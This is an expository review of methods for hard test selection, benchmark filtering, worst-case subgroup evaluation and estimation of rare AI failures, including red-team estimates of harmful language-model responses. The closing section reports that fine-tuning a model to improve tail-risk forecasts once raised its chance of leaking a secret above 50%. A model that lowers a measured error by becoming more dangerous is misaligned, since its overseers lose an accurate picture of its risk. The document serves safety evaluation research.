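Betten and colleagues tried MPTCS on simplified versions of four Atari games. They used 15 policies to select cases and 20 other policies of similar strength to evaluate them. Some candidate cases came from MDPFuzz, an existing tool that searches for failures of a single policy, and others came from a genetic algorithm that already favoured cases with high MPTCS scores.

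| Game | Evaluating policies that failed cases picked from one policy's failures (MDPFuzz) | Gain from MPTCS, MDPFuzz candidates | Gain from MPTCS, genetic algorithm | Candidates confirmed solvable (MDPFuzz) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 42% | 5 points | 23 points | 74% |
| Breakout | 24% | 17 points | 15 points | 63% |
| Seaquest | 50% | 10 points | 14 points | 89% |
| Space Invaders | 88% | 6 points | 6 points | 38% |

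The first column of results shows how often other policies failed in the same situations as the original one. In Breakout, where the player keeps a ball in the air with a paddle, about three-quarters of the other policies coped with those situations. In Space Invaders, nearly all the other policies failed too. Because the results vary so much even between simple games, a developer can't assume that a test built from one policy's failures will be hard for the next policy.

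MPTCS made the test harder in every game, but by no more than 17 points when it only filtered MDPFuzz's results, since a filter can only choose from the cases it receives. Even after filtering, most policies passed the average Breakout case. In Asterix, the gain was much larger when the search itself targeted cases that many policies fail.

Using more policies to select cases makes the test harder, but each added policy helps less. The highest possible score rises from 0.5 with two policies to 0.8 with five and 0.95 with 20, while the number of games to play grows in proportion to the number of policies. With only two policies, MPTCS has little advantage because any case that one passes and the other fails gets the top score.

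The niches had a clear effect in three of the four games. Betten and colleagues compared MPTCS with simply keeping the 2,500 highest-scoring cases. In Space Invaders, policies went through about 2 distinct situations per test case with the simple approach and about 31 with MPTCS. In Asterix, the evaluating policies failed 95% of the top 2,500 cases, but a single policy accounted for 91% of the passes. Those cases mostly exposed one weakness that this policy did not share. With niches, the passes were spread almost evenly over the 20 policies. In Breakout, the simplest game, the niches made little difference.

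All the policies for a game came from the same training program, so these results don't show whether the cases would be hard for policies trained in another way. MPTCS may also discard useful cases, because its solvability check removes any case that all 15 selecting policies fail. Such a case may be impossible, but it may instead reveal a weakness that all 15 share.

### Filtering benchmarks for difficulty

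Builders of language model benchmarks use similar filters because new models soon answer nearly every question in an old benchmark correctly. Wolfe's *The Anatomy of an LLM Benchmark* describes several examples. For MMLU-Pro (2024), the builders ran eight models on the questions in MMLU and removed the 5,886 that most of the models got right. They then added harder questions from other sources and increased the answer options from four to ten, which reduced the score for random guessing from 25% to 10%. The finished benchmark had about 12,000 questions.

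BIG-Bench is a collection of more than 200 tasks written by volunteers. BIG-Bench Hard kept 23 of them on which models did worse than the average human. By early 2025 the best models had nearly perfect scores on those as well. BIG-Bench Extra Hard (2025) replaced each of the 23 tasks with a harder one that tests a similar kind of reasoning, typically with 200 questions. Its developers repeatedly tested draft tasks on two versions of Google's Gemini and, when the models solved a task easily, replaced it or added harder examples.

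This is often called adversarial filtering, because the builders keep changing the test until particular models fail. MMLU-Pro removed easy questions once, whereas here the builders use the models' failures both to choose among old questions and to write new ones. Both procedures make scores harder to interpret, particularly for the models used as filters.

BIG-Bench Extra Hard also aims to make questions harder by correcting weaknesses in BIG-Bench Hard's design. About 35% of BIG-Bench Hard's tasks had only two possible answers, so guessing earned a high score, and some tasks had shortcuts that let a model answer correctly without the intended reasoning. The questions were also short, averaging about 700 characters. Removing shortcuts and lengthening the inputs can lower scores without making the underlying problem more obscure.

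### Wrong labels and impossible questions

A filter that keeps the questions models get wrong also keeps questions whose answer key is wrong. Suppose 50 questions in a pool of 1,000 have the wrong answer in the key, and the builders keep only the questions that one model fails. Whenever the model answers one of those 50 correctly, its answer doesn't match the key, so the question stays in the test set.

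| Questions for which the model gives the true answer | Valid questions it fails | Mislabelled questions it "fails" | Mislabelled share of the filtered test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 190 | at least 40 | at least 17% |
| 90% | 95 | at least 45 | at least 32% |
| 98% | 19 | at least 49 | at least 72% |

Only 5% of the original pool was mislabelled. A better filtering model makes mislabelled questions a larger share of the "hard" set. Using several strong models as filters may not help, because they will tend to agree on the true answer to a mislabelled question and all be scored as wrong.

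Error rates of this size are realistic. For MMLU-Redux, researchers inspected 100 questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects and estimated that 6.5% of MMLU's questions contain errors, including unclear wording and wrong answers. They flagged 57% of the virology questions they inspected. When they scored models only on the virology questions they had not flagged, Llama 3.1 405B rose from 16th place to first.

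MMLU-Pro therefore had human reviewers check the questions after filtering. They looked for bad questions, wrong answers, and options marked wrong that were actually right. Gemini 1.5 Pro then flagged remaining problems for a second human review. Checking after filtering saves reviewers from spending time on questions that the test won't include.

Rankings of unlabelled inputs have similar problems, since photographs that confuse a classifier may also confuse the people labelling them. RTS, a ranking method included in both Li and colleagues' and Abbasishahkoo and colleagues' comparisons, is designed to identify such "noise" from the classifier's probabilities and rank it last. RTS usually found fewer errors or faults than DeepGini, but both comparisons treat the recorded labels as correct, so a method gets no credit for avoiding inputs with doubtful labels.

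MPTCS's solution of requiring at least one success works for games because a policy can't survive an impossible situation by luck. It is much weaker for multiple-choice questions. If eight models guess at random among four options, there is a 90% chance that at least one will match the answer key, even if the key is wrong.

GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, used one group of people to check that the answers were right and another to check that the questions were hard. After an expert wrote a question, two other experts in the same field tried to answer it, and then three people with expertise in other fields tried with full access to the internet. The strictest version, GPQA Diamond, keeps a question only if both experts in the field agreed with the official answer and at most one of the three outsiders got it right. Experts should reject a wrong official answer, and even if both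 guessed among the four options, they would both match it only once in 16 times. The outsiders spent nearly 40 minutes on each question on average, and Diamond kept only 198 of the 546 questions.

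## Measuring performance on the worst subpopulation of a given size

To check whether a model's failures fall mainly on one kind of person or request, evaluators usually compare average results across a fixed list of groups, such as men and women or younger and older patients. This can miss a group that only a combination of attributes picks out. In *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024) examine a leading model for predicting doses of warfarin, a blood thinner whose correct dose can vary tenfold between patients. When they split the model's errors by age and race together, they found large differences that neither attribute showed alone.

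The invented example below shows how this can happen. The error rate is the share of patients for whom a model predicts a badly wrong dose.

| Group | Share of patients | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Women under 50 | 40% | 10% |
| Women 50 or over | 10% | 60% |
| Men under 50 | 10% | 40% |
| Men 50 or over | 40% | 15% |

The model's error rate is 20% for both women and men, 16% for patients under 50, and 24% for older patients. You cannot tell from these figures that the model is wrong for 60% of older women. Checking every combination of attributes soon becomes impractical, because ten yes/no attributes have 1,024 combinations and attributes like age have no natural dividing lines.

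### From groups to a tail average

Li and colleagues' solution doesn't need a list of groups. The evaluator chooses some attributes, called Z, and a minimum size η. The worst-case subpopulation performance is the highest average loss over any subpopulation that Z can describe and that makes up at least a fraction η of the data. It equals the CVaR of the expected loss given Z, for the following reasons:

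1. The expected loss given Z is the model's average loss among people with the same attributes. In the example, it is one of the four error rates.
2. A subpopulation described by Z can contain more of one group and less of another, but it can't single out the people within a group for whom the model happened to fail. Its average loss is therefore a weighted average of the expected losses.
3. The highest such average comes from taking the people with the highest expected loss first and working down until they make up a fraction η of the data. Taking more people could only lower the average or leave it unchanged.

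With η = 20%, the worst subpopulation contains the older women and the younger men, and its error rate is 50%. With η = 50%, it also contains three-quarters of the older men, and its error rate is 29%.

Because each patient's result is pass or fail, averaging over the worst individual patients would not show how the errors were spread across the groups. At η = 20%, the CVaR would be 100% regardless of the spread.

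### Estimating it from one test set

When only a few people share the same attributes, the evaluator can't measure their expected loss directly. Li and colleagues therefore train a second model to predict it. Their estimator has two stages, learning the expected loss and then averaging its tail:

1. Split the test data into several parts and set one aside.
2. On the other parts, train a model to predict the loss from Z. Any machine learning method will do.
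3. On the same parts, find the cutoff that a fraction η of the predicted losses exceed.
4. On the part set aside, average the highest fraction η of the predicted losses.
5. Add a correction. For each case above the cutoff, subtract the predicted loss from the actual loss. Add up these differences and divide by η times the number of cases in the part set aside.
6. Repeat with each part set aside in turn, and average the results.

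If the data were not split, the loss model might memorise which patients the dosing model happened to get wrong and so create a tail by chance.

The correction adjusts for errors in the loss model. Suppose the model predicts error rates of 50% for older women and 30% for younger men, both 10 points too low, and is right about the other two groups. With η = 20%, the average in step 4 is 40%. The actual losses in the tail average 10 points higher, so the correction raises the estimate to the true value of 50%.

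A correction can't make up for a badly wrong ranking. If the loss model wrongly predicted a low error rate for older women, they would never enter the tail and the estimate would be too low. Misranking patients close to the cutoff has little effect on the estimate, because their expected losses are similar.

Li and colleagues prove that on large samples the estimate's error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, even though the loss model's error may shrink more slowly, at a rate of about n^(−1/3). The evaluator can also use this result to compute a confidence interval. Their bounds for finite samples grow in proportion to 1/η. In one version, the complexity of Z matters only through its effect on how well the loss model predicts new cases, so Z can include text or images if a model can learn to predict losses from them.

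### The robustness certificate

An evaluator who can't choose a value of η can instead set a maximum acceptable loss and find the smallest subpopulation size at which the worst-case loss doesn't exceed it. Li and colleagues call this size a certificate of robustness. If the maximum acceptable error rate in the dosing example is 40%, the certificate is 28%. At that size, the worst subpopulation consists of the two worst groups and a fifth of the older men, and its error rate is exactly 40%. Every larger subpopulation that age and sex can describe is also within the limit. A smaller certificate is better, and this one doesn't guarantee an acceptable error rate for older women, who make up only 10% of patients.

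Li and colleagues' estimator for the certificate leaves out the correction in step 5. If the loss model's predictions are 10 points too low for the two worst groups, the estimator would give a certificate of 20% instead of 28%, making the dosing model look safer than it is. An evaluator can avoid this by calculating the corrected loss at several sizes and finding the size at which it crosses the limit.

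### Warfarin doses and satellite images

Li and colleagues compared linear regression with three other methods, including random forests, on the warfarin data from 4,788 patients. They let Z contain every recorded patient feature. Linear regression did about as well as the others even at η = 5%, so its simplicity doesn't seem to make it worse on small groups. But all four models did badly in the tail, where the loss was up to six times the average.

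In their second study, Li and colleagues compared four models for classifying satellite images into 62 kinds of land use. Three were pretrained on ImageNet, and the fourth was a version of CLIP, a model trained on 400 million captioned images. They estimated the tail losses on images from 2002 to 2013, then checked their choice of model on images from 2016 to 2018.

| Model | Accuracy, earlier images | Loss, earlier images | Accuracy, later images | Loss, later images | Accuracy, later images from Africa |
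|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP WiSE-FT | 61% | 2.78 | 56% | 2.84 | 38% |
| DenseNet ERM | 61% | 2.78 | 53% | 3.50 | 33% |
| DenseNet IRM | 59% | 2.44 | 51% | 2.94 | 31% |
| DPN-68 | 61% | 2.75 | 53% | 3.55 | 31% |

DenseNet IRM had the lowest average loss on the earlier images, but the CLIP model had a lower worst-case subpopulation loss, and the gap widened as η shrank. The CLIP model was indeed the best of the four on the later images. Two other comparisons, each between a CLIP model and an ImageNet model of similar accuracy, had the same result. At η = 10%, the worst-case losses were 3.47 for CLIP and 5.05 for ResNet-18 in one comparison, and 3.54 for CLIP and 6.07 for VGG-11 in the other.

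The CLIP model's average loss was originally 1.6, while the other models' losses were between 2.4 and 2.8, so choosing by average loss would also have favored it. To make the choice harder, Li and colleagues changed the CLIP model's temperature, a setting that makes a model's probabilities more or less extreme without changing its top answer, until its average loss matched the worst of the others.

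That adjustment may explain part of CLIP's advantage in the tail. CLIP's loss was 3.08 on the later African images, barely above its 2.78 on the earlier images, although its accuracy was 23 points lower. This suggests that the adjustment left CLIP with low confidence in nearly all its answers, which would prevent very large losses. Temperature doesn't affect accuracy, though, and CLIP was also the most accurate model on the later images.

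A higher tail loss doesn't always mean a larger drop in accuracy. VGG-11 had a higher tail loss than ResNet-18, but its accuracy fell less, from 51% to 45%, compared with 48% to 40% for ResNet-18.

### Choosing the attributes and the size

The result depends heavily on Z. The table shows the worst-case error rate in the dosing example at η = 20% for four choices.

| Attributes in Z | Worst-case error rate |
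|---|---|
| Sex | 20% |
| Age group | 24% |
| Sex and age group | 50% |
| Every feature and the correct dose | 100% |

If Z contains too few attributes, the method can't separate weak groups from the larger groups around them. But when Z includes every feature and the correct label, each patient is in effect a separate group, and the method just picks the worst individual cases. In the satellite study, adding the correct label to Z made the worst-case loss much higher for all four models.

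Adding attributes can only raise the true worst-case loss or leave it unchanged. Kallus (2022), in *Treatment Effect Risk*, proves an equivalent result for policies that help some people and harm others: the average effect on the worst-affected 10% is always at least as bad as attributes alone can show. Kallus also warns that attributes may predict outcomes better for some people than for others, so that harm to one group is visible while harm to another is hidden by averaging. The same could happen with a model's losses if Z describes one group of users in more detail than another.

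η can come from the smallest group that the evaluator wants to protect. Li and colleagues suggest 5% for warfarin because that is the share of patients in the smallest racial group aged 50 or over. A smaller η protects smaller groups but needs more data.

If η is no larger than the smallest group of concern, the CVaR over single cases is also an upper limit on the worst group's loss, but the limit can be very loose. In the dosing example with η = 10%, the CVaR is 100%, whereas the worst group's error rate is 60%. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) found in *Just Train Twice* that minimizing CVaR over single cases was also a poor way to train models for their worst groups. Training one model, then training another with extra weight on the first one's mistakes, gave much better accuracy for the worst group.

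Sometimes evaluators want some attributes to vary while others stay fixed. In *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift*, Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2020) studied how a model for diagnosing sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, would perform in hospitals where doctors order a laboratory test more or less often. An unrestricted search might return a subpopulation with an unusual mix of ages, which would show little about the effect of testing habits. They therefore searched only for subpopulations with the same demographics and rate of sepsis as the full data.

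The estimate could be checked against a second hospital, which had similar patients but ordered the test for 23% of them instead of 11%. In the first hospital's data, the worst subpopulation with a 23% ordering rate made up 39% of patients. The model's accuracy at the second hospital was about the same as the estimate for that subpopulation. This is encouraging, but it is a check of one model at one additional hospital, and the estimate is a worst case that a new hospital needn't match. The method also can't estimate performance in situations missing from the data, such as intensive care when the data come from an emergency department.

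### A dispute about the cutoff

Subbaswamy and colleagues' estimator is very similar to Li and colleagues'. Both draw on *Assessing External Validity Over Worst-case Subpopulations* (Jeong and Namkoong, 2020), which estimated the worst average effect of a treatment over any subpopulation of a given size. The two estimators differ in step 4, where Subbaswamy and colleagues use the cutoff learned from the other parts of the data, while Li and colleagues find the best cutoff again on the part set aside. Li and colleagues argue that a learned cutoff is a second source of error that needs its own correction. They say that the proof in the earlier paper is wrong and that its estimator "does not appear debiased".

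The objection to the estimator seems too strong. With a fixed cutoff t, step 4 calculates the Rockafellar–Uryasev sum, which is lowest at the correct cutoff and nearly flat around it, so small errors in t hardly change the result. For example, if the expected losses are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and η = 20%, the correct cutoff of 0.80 gives a CVaR of 0.900, and a cutoff of 0.82 gives 0.901. Both estimators also include the same kind of correction for the loss model, so they should give nearly the same answer on large test sets, although this doesn't show that every step of the disputed proof is valid.

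There appears to be no published reply. Subbaswamy has continued to use the method, most notably in a system that describes the subpopulations where the method finds poor performance.

### Finding and naming weak groups

Developers can learn from a worst-case loss that a model performs poorly on some group, but they need a description of that group before they can collect more data or warn users. *A data-driven framework for identifying patient subgroups* (Subbaswamy, Sahiner and colleagues, 2024) presents AFISP, a system that finds the worst subpopulation and then describes it by learning simple rules that separate its members from everyone else.

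One test of AFISP used a model that predicts which hospital patients will deteriorate, with data from 60,998 hospital stays and 91 features. Performance was measured by AUROC, the chance that the model gives a higher risk score to a patient who deteriorated than to one who didn't. The AUROC was 0.986 overall and 0.919 in the worst 5%. From the worst 10%, AFISP extracted 13 groups. The model performed worst on the group of 562 patients with both anaemia and a nonspecific lung disease, with an AUROC of 0.81. Nine of the 13 groups were defined by two or more features, so checking one feature at a time would have missed those nine.

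An older program, SliceFinder, checks every combination of up to two features. It searched 34,716 groups and reported 748 weak ones, including all 13 that AFISP found. Many of the 748 overlapped, which makes the list hard to use. On simulated data with one planted weak group, SliceFinder found the group in about 95% of trials and AFISP in 83%. AFISP is faster with thousands of features and produces a shorter list, but a developer who must not miss a group has reason to prefer the exhaustive search when it is feasible.

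Both programs need a table of features, and benchmark questions rarely come with one. *TIDE* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to create the groups. The language model reads the questions and suggests several ways to divide them, for example by topic or type of reasoning, without access to any model's results. TIDE then uses the result matrix to choose among the suggestions, favouring divisions that make each model's results more consistent within a group and the differences between models larger. It repeats this within each group, producing a tree of increasingly specific skills.

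Chen and colleagues built trees for five models on four benchmarks, using 1,500 questions from each benchmark, and checked the weak groups on another 1,500. In 19 of 20 comparisons, accuracy on the new questions was further below the model's overall score in TIDE's weak groups than in those of EvalTree, which groups questions by meaning. TIDE's gap was 20 to 33 points on BIG-Bench Hard, but only 1 to 12 points on MMLU-Pro. In a separate test, choosing among the language model's suggestions at random, instead of using the evaluated model's results, reduced the gap from 13.6 points to 1.5.

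Some of the differences that TIDE reports between models may be partly due to chance. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 had nearly the same overall score on MMLU-Pro, but scored 61.9% and 81.0% on questions about anatomical structure. Those percentages correspond to 13 and 17 correct answers out of 21, so the gap may be just four questions. It is also the largest gap in the tree, and the largest of many noisy differences tends to be an overestimate. TIDE also stops dividing a group when every model fails every question in it, so a weakness that all the models share can stay hidden inside a broad category.

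Other recent methods differ mainly in where the groups come from. Early programs relied on recorded metadata, but *BehaviorBox* (2025) points out that this metadata may not include the category that matters. *FailureScope* (Saban, 2026) groups questions by which models pass and fail them. Across 2,664 tasks and 18 models, a sample of 50 tasks chosen with these groups had a rank correlation of 0.81, compared with 0.34 for a random selection. For systems that locate objects in images, *GH-ESD* (2025) uses a language model to suggest failure patterns and a vision-language model to look for them in the images.

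People can also check whether errors belong together. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2025) studied errors in detecting toxic comments, where a model may do badly on comments about one demographic group. Its program chooses which errors to show to an annotator, who decides whether each belongs to the group. For several groups, the program identified the members with competitive accuracy using 2–10% of the available labels. All these methods require choosing how many groups to report. *CB-SLICE* (2026) notes that this number strongly affects the quality of the groups, but researchers often choose it by rule of thumb.

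## Estimating rare, severe failures with a limited number of runs

The methods for finding weak groups rely on failures that a test has already exposed. If a model fails once in 10,000 runs, a test of 1,000 runs will usually contain no failures. An evaluator can still calculate how common failures might be, and can get more information out of each run in several ways. This section concerns failures that are rare across runs, so a test case that the model nearly always passes can still matter.

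### What a clean test rules out

If a model fails with probability p on each run, independently of the other runs, the chance of no failures in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper bound on the failure rate of about 3/n when no failures are observed, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

| Runs without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Chance of missing a 1-in-10,000 failure |
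|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 90% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 37% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 5% |

A 1-in-10,000 failure therefore has a 63% chance of appearing at least once in 10,000 uses.

A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so showing that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes 47,000 runs instead of 30,000. If engineers change the model to fix that failure, they have to start counting again because the earlier runs tested a different model.

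The bound also requires independent runs. Suppose an evaluator runs 100 prompts 30 times each and sees no failures. Treating these as 3,000 independent runs gives a bound of 0.1%. But if the model always fails on 1% of prompts and never on the others, there is a 37% chance that the 100 prompts include none of the failing ones, however many times each is run.

A test with no failures limits the estimated failure rate only for the kinds of cases it included. *Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026) describes a system that translates plain English into an engineering language and keeps revising until a checker finds no errors. It succeeded in all 604 combinations of prompt and model, which puts the failure rate below about 0.5% with 95% confidence. The paper limits this claim to the mixture of cases it tested.

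A test run without failures is also much better evidence against common failures than against rare ones. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compares two possible failure rates, one twice the other, for a model that gave no harmful response to 520 prompts. If the rates are 1% and 0.5%, this result is about 14 times as likely under the lower one. If they are 0.1% and 0.05%, it is only 1.3 times as likely. Even 100,000 runs without a failure can't halve the odds that the higher rate is the true one if that rate is below about 1 in 70,000. Kaur audited eight test suites and concludes that they are large enough for common harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

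Evaluators sometimes judge reliability from the average of a few runs instead, which can be badly misleading. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) tested rules for deciding whether a way of fine-tuning a model will rarely produce a score below 0.70. Rules based on the mean or median approved nearly as many candidates after five runs as after 59, and nearly half of the approved candidates exceeded the acceptable failure rate in further runs. Subtracting two standard deviations from the mean was safer with many runs, but with few runs it approved more candidates. The paper recommends a rule that targets the failure probability directly and approves nothing when runs are too few. The zero-failure bound meets both conditions. Even 58 runs without a failure are too few for it to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 5%.

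### Importance sampling

Importance sampling makes failures more frequent during a test and then corrects for having done so. The evaluator draws cases from a distribution that favors failures and gives each run a weight:

weight = probability of the case in ordinary use / probability of the case in the test

The estimated failure rate is the sum of the weights of the failed runs, divided by the total number of runs.

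Suppose another vehicle suddenly cuts in front of a simulated car in 0.1% of ordinary runs. The car crashes in 10% of the runs with a cut-in and never in the others, so the true crash rate is 100 per million runs. A test of 1,000 ordinary runs has a 90% chance of containing no crash. If the evaluator instead puts a cut-in into half of the runs, about 50 will end in a crash. Cut-ins are now 500 times as common as in ordinary use, so each crash counts as 1/500 of a crash. With 50 crashes, the estimate is 50/500 = 0.1 crashes per 1,000 runs, or 100 per million. Its standard error is 14 per million, compared with 316 per million for the test of ordinary runs.

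This works well because the evaluator knew what causes crashes. Suppose the car also crashes in 1 of every 10,000 runs without a cut-in, because low sun blinds its camera. The true rate is then about 200 crashes per million runs. The table gives the standard error of the estimate, in crashes per million, for tests of 1,000 runs.

| Share of test runs with a cut-in | Only cut-ins cause crashes | Low sun also causes crashes |
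|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, as in ordinary use | 316 | 447 |
| 50% | 14 | 447 |
| 99% | 9.5 | 3,160 |
| 100% | 9.5 | 9.5, but the estimate is 100 too low |

With 99% cut-ins, the test is seven times less precise than ordinary sampling. Runs without a cut-in are so scarce that each has a weight of about 100. Most tests contain no low-sun crash and give an estimate near 100 per million. About one test in 1,000 contains such a crash, which adds 100,000 per million to its estimate. An evaluator who runs only one test will probably see a stable-looking result that is half the true rate.

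If every run is a cut-in, the test can never reveal the second cause, however many runs it has. This breaks a condition stated in *Adaptive Testing for Connected and Automated Vehicles with Sparse Control Variates* (2022), that the test must be able to draw every case that could end in an accident. A simple precaution is to draw at least half the runs from ordinary conditions. No weight can then exceed 2, so the variance can't be much more than twice that of ordinary sampling.

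### Driving systems and language models

Rare-event sampling is an established way to test autonomous vehicles, because crashes are rare and road tests endanger the public. *A behavior driven approach for sampling rare event situations for autonomous vehicles* (2019) calculates that estimating a 1-in-1,000 event to within 1% of its true rate would take about ten million ordinary samples. In *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018) built a simulator that can test a complete driving system, including the neural networks that interpret its surroundings. They used adaptive importance sampling, which uses the results of earlier runs to choose where to look for crashes.

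In a highway scenario, this method was 2 to 20 times faster than ordinary sampling. The cut-in example needed about 500 times fewer runs, but there the evaluator knew the cause of the crashes in advance. Such simulations estimate the probability of a crash in the simulated traffic, so the estimate is only as good as the traffic model.

A language model may fail only rarely on a given prompt, because its responses vary. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) used importance sampling to estimate the probability that a model gives a harmful response to a particular query. They sampled from an altered version of the model that misbehaves more often, then weighted each response by how likely the original model was to produce it. Mixing the altered model with the original kept the weights from becoming too large. The estimates generally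 agreed with those from much larger samples of the original model's responses. However, the method requires access to the model's parameters, and any mistakes by the automated judge that labels responses as harmful carry over into the estimates.

A simulated crash is harmless, but deliberately causing failures in an agent with access to real accounts or equipment could do damage. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives this risk as a reason to extrapolate from milder results instead.

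### Tail-Influence Sampling

When a run consists of several steps, the evaluator may be able to test the steps separately. Suppose a language model answers a question and then reviews its answer several times. An evaluator can write the review prompt for any answer and confidence level without waiting for a run that produces them. Tail-Influence Sampling, which Bourigault and colleagues published in September 2026, decides how often to query each step when the goal is to estimate CVaR, the average result in the worst fraction η of runs. It has four stages:

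1. Query every step the same number of times in a small pilot, and use the results to build a rough model of complete runs.
2. For each pilot outcome, calculate how it shifts the estimated CVaR, adding up its effects if the step occurs more than once in a run. The step's influence score is the standard deviation of these shifts.
3. Divide most of the remaining queries among the steps in proportion to their scores, and spread a small share evenly.
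4. Discard the pilot and estimate CVaR from the new queries.

This is Neyman allocation, described in the first section for stratified sampling, with a different measure of variability.

A step's variability and how often runs visit it can be poor guides to its influence. In one of the paper's examples, each run visits one of ten steps, all equally likely. The first returns 0 a tenth of the time and 5/9 otherwise. The other nine return 1/3 or 2/3 with equal probability. All ten have the same mean and variance, but only the first can produce a result below 1/3, so it alone determines how bad the worst 10% of runs are. With an average of 100 queries per step, including the pilot, Tail-Influence Sampling's mean squared error was about a fifth of that from splitting the queries equally among the steps.

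The same method did much worse when all ten steps had equal influence. Each step had a 1% chance of returning 0 on any query, so a pilot with 40 queries per step had a 67% chance of missing a 0 at any given step. The method gave low scores and few further queries to the steps where this happened. Its error was 5.4 times that of splitting the queries equally across steps.

To guard against this, Bourigault and colleagues designed an "anchored" version, which averages the influence-based shares with shares based on how often runs visit each step. Every step then gets at least half of what either method would give it. In large samples, this keeps the variance to at most about twice that of the better method.

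They tested both versions on three tasks with η = 10%. In CliffWalking, an agent crosses a slippery grid beside a cliff, and each move has a two-in-three chance of sending it sideways. In the MMLU-Pro task, a language model answers a multiple-choice question and reviews its answer five times. In the FinQA task, a model picks one of eight candidate answers to a question about a financial report and reviews its choice twice. The table shows the anchored version's mean squared error divided by that of each of two alternatives, with an average of 400 queries per step. Values below 1 favor the anchored version.

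| Task | Compared with visitation-based sampling | Compared with full runs |
|---|---|---|
| CliffWalking | 0.68 | 0.27 |
| MMLU-Pro, six models | 0.56–0.75 | 0.65–1.02 |
| FinQA, Phi-4-mini | 0.81–0.86 | 0.77–0.88 |
| FinQA, Qwen3-4B | 1.41–1.50 | 1.62–1.74 |

The original version did even better on CliffWalking, where its error was 41% lower than that of visitation-based sampling and 76% lower than that of full runs. But on MMLU-Pro, its error was 1.2 to 20 times that of visitation-based sampling, and for two of the six models it did worse than an equal split. The anchored version is therefore safer when the pilot may have missed something.

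The anchored version's advantage over full runs can grow when runs are longer. With six calls instead of three on FinQA, its error for Phi-4-mini fell to 0.29 times the error of full runs for one review method and 0.41 times for the other. For Qwen3-4B, full runs remained more accurate. This model behaves almost deterministically on many of the questions, so the pilot seldom includes the rare errors that matter.

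Targeting the tail does not help when imperfect results are rarer than η, since CVaR then depends only on the mean, as explained earlier. The method must also make up for the queries used in its pilot. If the pilot uses a quarter of the budget, each remaining query must be at least a third more informative than it would have been without the pilot, even if the pilot identifies the ideal shares.

Bourigault and colleagues suggest using the pilot to decide whether to target the tail. The evaluator calculates the ideal shares for estimating CVaR and for estimating the mean. If switching from one to the other would move at least 21% of the queries, the evaluator uses the anchored version. Otherwise, the evaluator uses a similar method that targets the mean. This rule chose the better method, or one about as good, in 141 of 148 comparisons. Four of the seven mistakes involved Qwen3-4B on FinQA,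 where a small pilot made the two sets of shares look more different than they were.

The language model experiments drew outcomes from probabilities calculated in advance, so they measured how many queries the method saves, but not how much time or money. The method also depends on being able to restart from any step, which is easy in a simulator but often impossible for an agent that changes live websites or databases.

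### Forecasting the worst of many uses

Extreme value theory is a branch of statistics about the largest values in big samples. Hydrologists use it to estimate the height of floods worse than any on record. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used it in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* to forecast failures from a test that may not have produced any. Their method needs a continuous measure of risk for each query, such as the probability that the model's response is harmful. Queries with probabilities of 0.1% and 0.001% will both usually get a harmless response in a single trial, but the first is 100 times as likely to get a harmful one.

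The forecast assumes that the highest probabilities follow a regular pattern. Written as powers of ten, their exponents shrink by the same proportion each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose 1 query in 100 has a failure probability of at least 10⁻⁴, and 1 in 1,000 has at least 10⁻³. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 4 to 3, so the forecast continues as follows:

| Share of queries | Exponent | Failure probability of at least |
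|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 4 | 0.01% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 (forecast) | 2.25 | 0.56% |
| 1 in 100,000 (forecast) | 1.69 | 2.1% |

The method converts each probability p to the score −log(−log p), plots the ten highest scores against the logarithm of how rare they are, fits a straight line to them, and extends the line. Extreme value theory gives some reason to expect a straight line for many but not all distributions.

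Jones and colleagues used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability of a harmful response among 10,000 to 90,000 queries that asked for dangerous information. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they make a model look safer than it is. Most of these experiments measured the probability of one exact harmful sentence, which takes little compute but leaves out other wordings of the same information.

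Angell and colleagues combined their importance sampling estimates with this kind of forecast. If a share s of the test queries exceed a given level of risk, the chance that at least one of n new queries does so is 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ. With s = 1% and n = 100, the chance is 63%. The researchers had a language model reword 309 queries in 25 ways each, then randomly assigned 30% of the resulting 7,725 queries to a test set and 70% to a simulated deployment. Forecasts from the test set closely matched the risks in the simulated deployment.

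This was a fairly easy check, however, because the deployment set was only 2.3 times the size of the test set. The split was also random, so nearly all of the 309 original queries must have had rewordings in both. The result supports forecasts for new wordings of familiar requests, but it provides little evidence about new kinds of request.

### Training a model to have a predictable tail

Schwarzer and Niekum give three reasons the straight-line forecast can be wrong. The highest test scores depend partly on luck, which on average makes the forecast slightly too high when it uses ten scores. The tail may also be curved, which can make the forecast too high or too low. The test may also lack a rare kind of input that appears in deployment, which makes the forecast too low. On real user prompts marked as toxic, the forecast underestimated the highest probability of an offensive opening word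 for all 11 language models they tested.

One solution is to fine-tune the model to make the forecast more accurate. Training repeatedly splits a large set of tasks into a small test set and a large simulated deployment, forecasts the highest deployment scores from the test set, and adjusts the model to reduce the forecast error.

A model could reduce the forecast error by becoming more dangerous. In one early experiment, the squared forecast error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the model's highest probability of leaking a secret rose from about 11% to over 50%. The main version of the method therefore uses only the parts of each adjustment that would lower a task's risk score.

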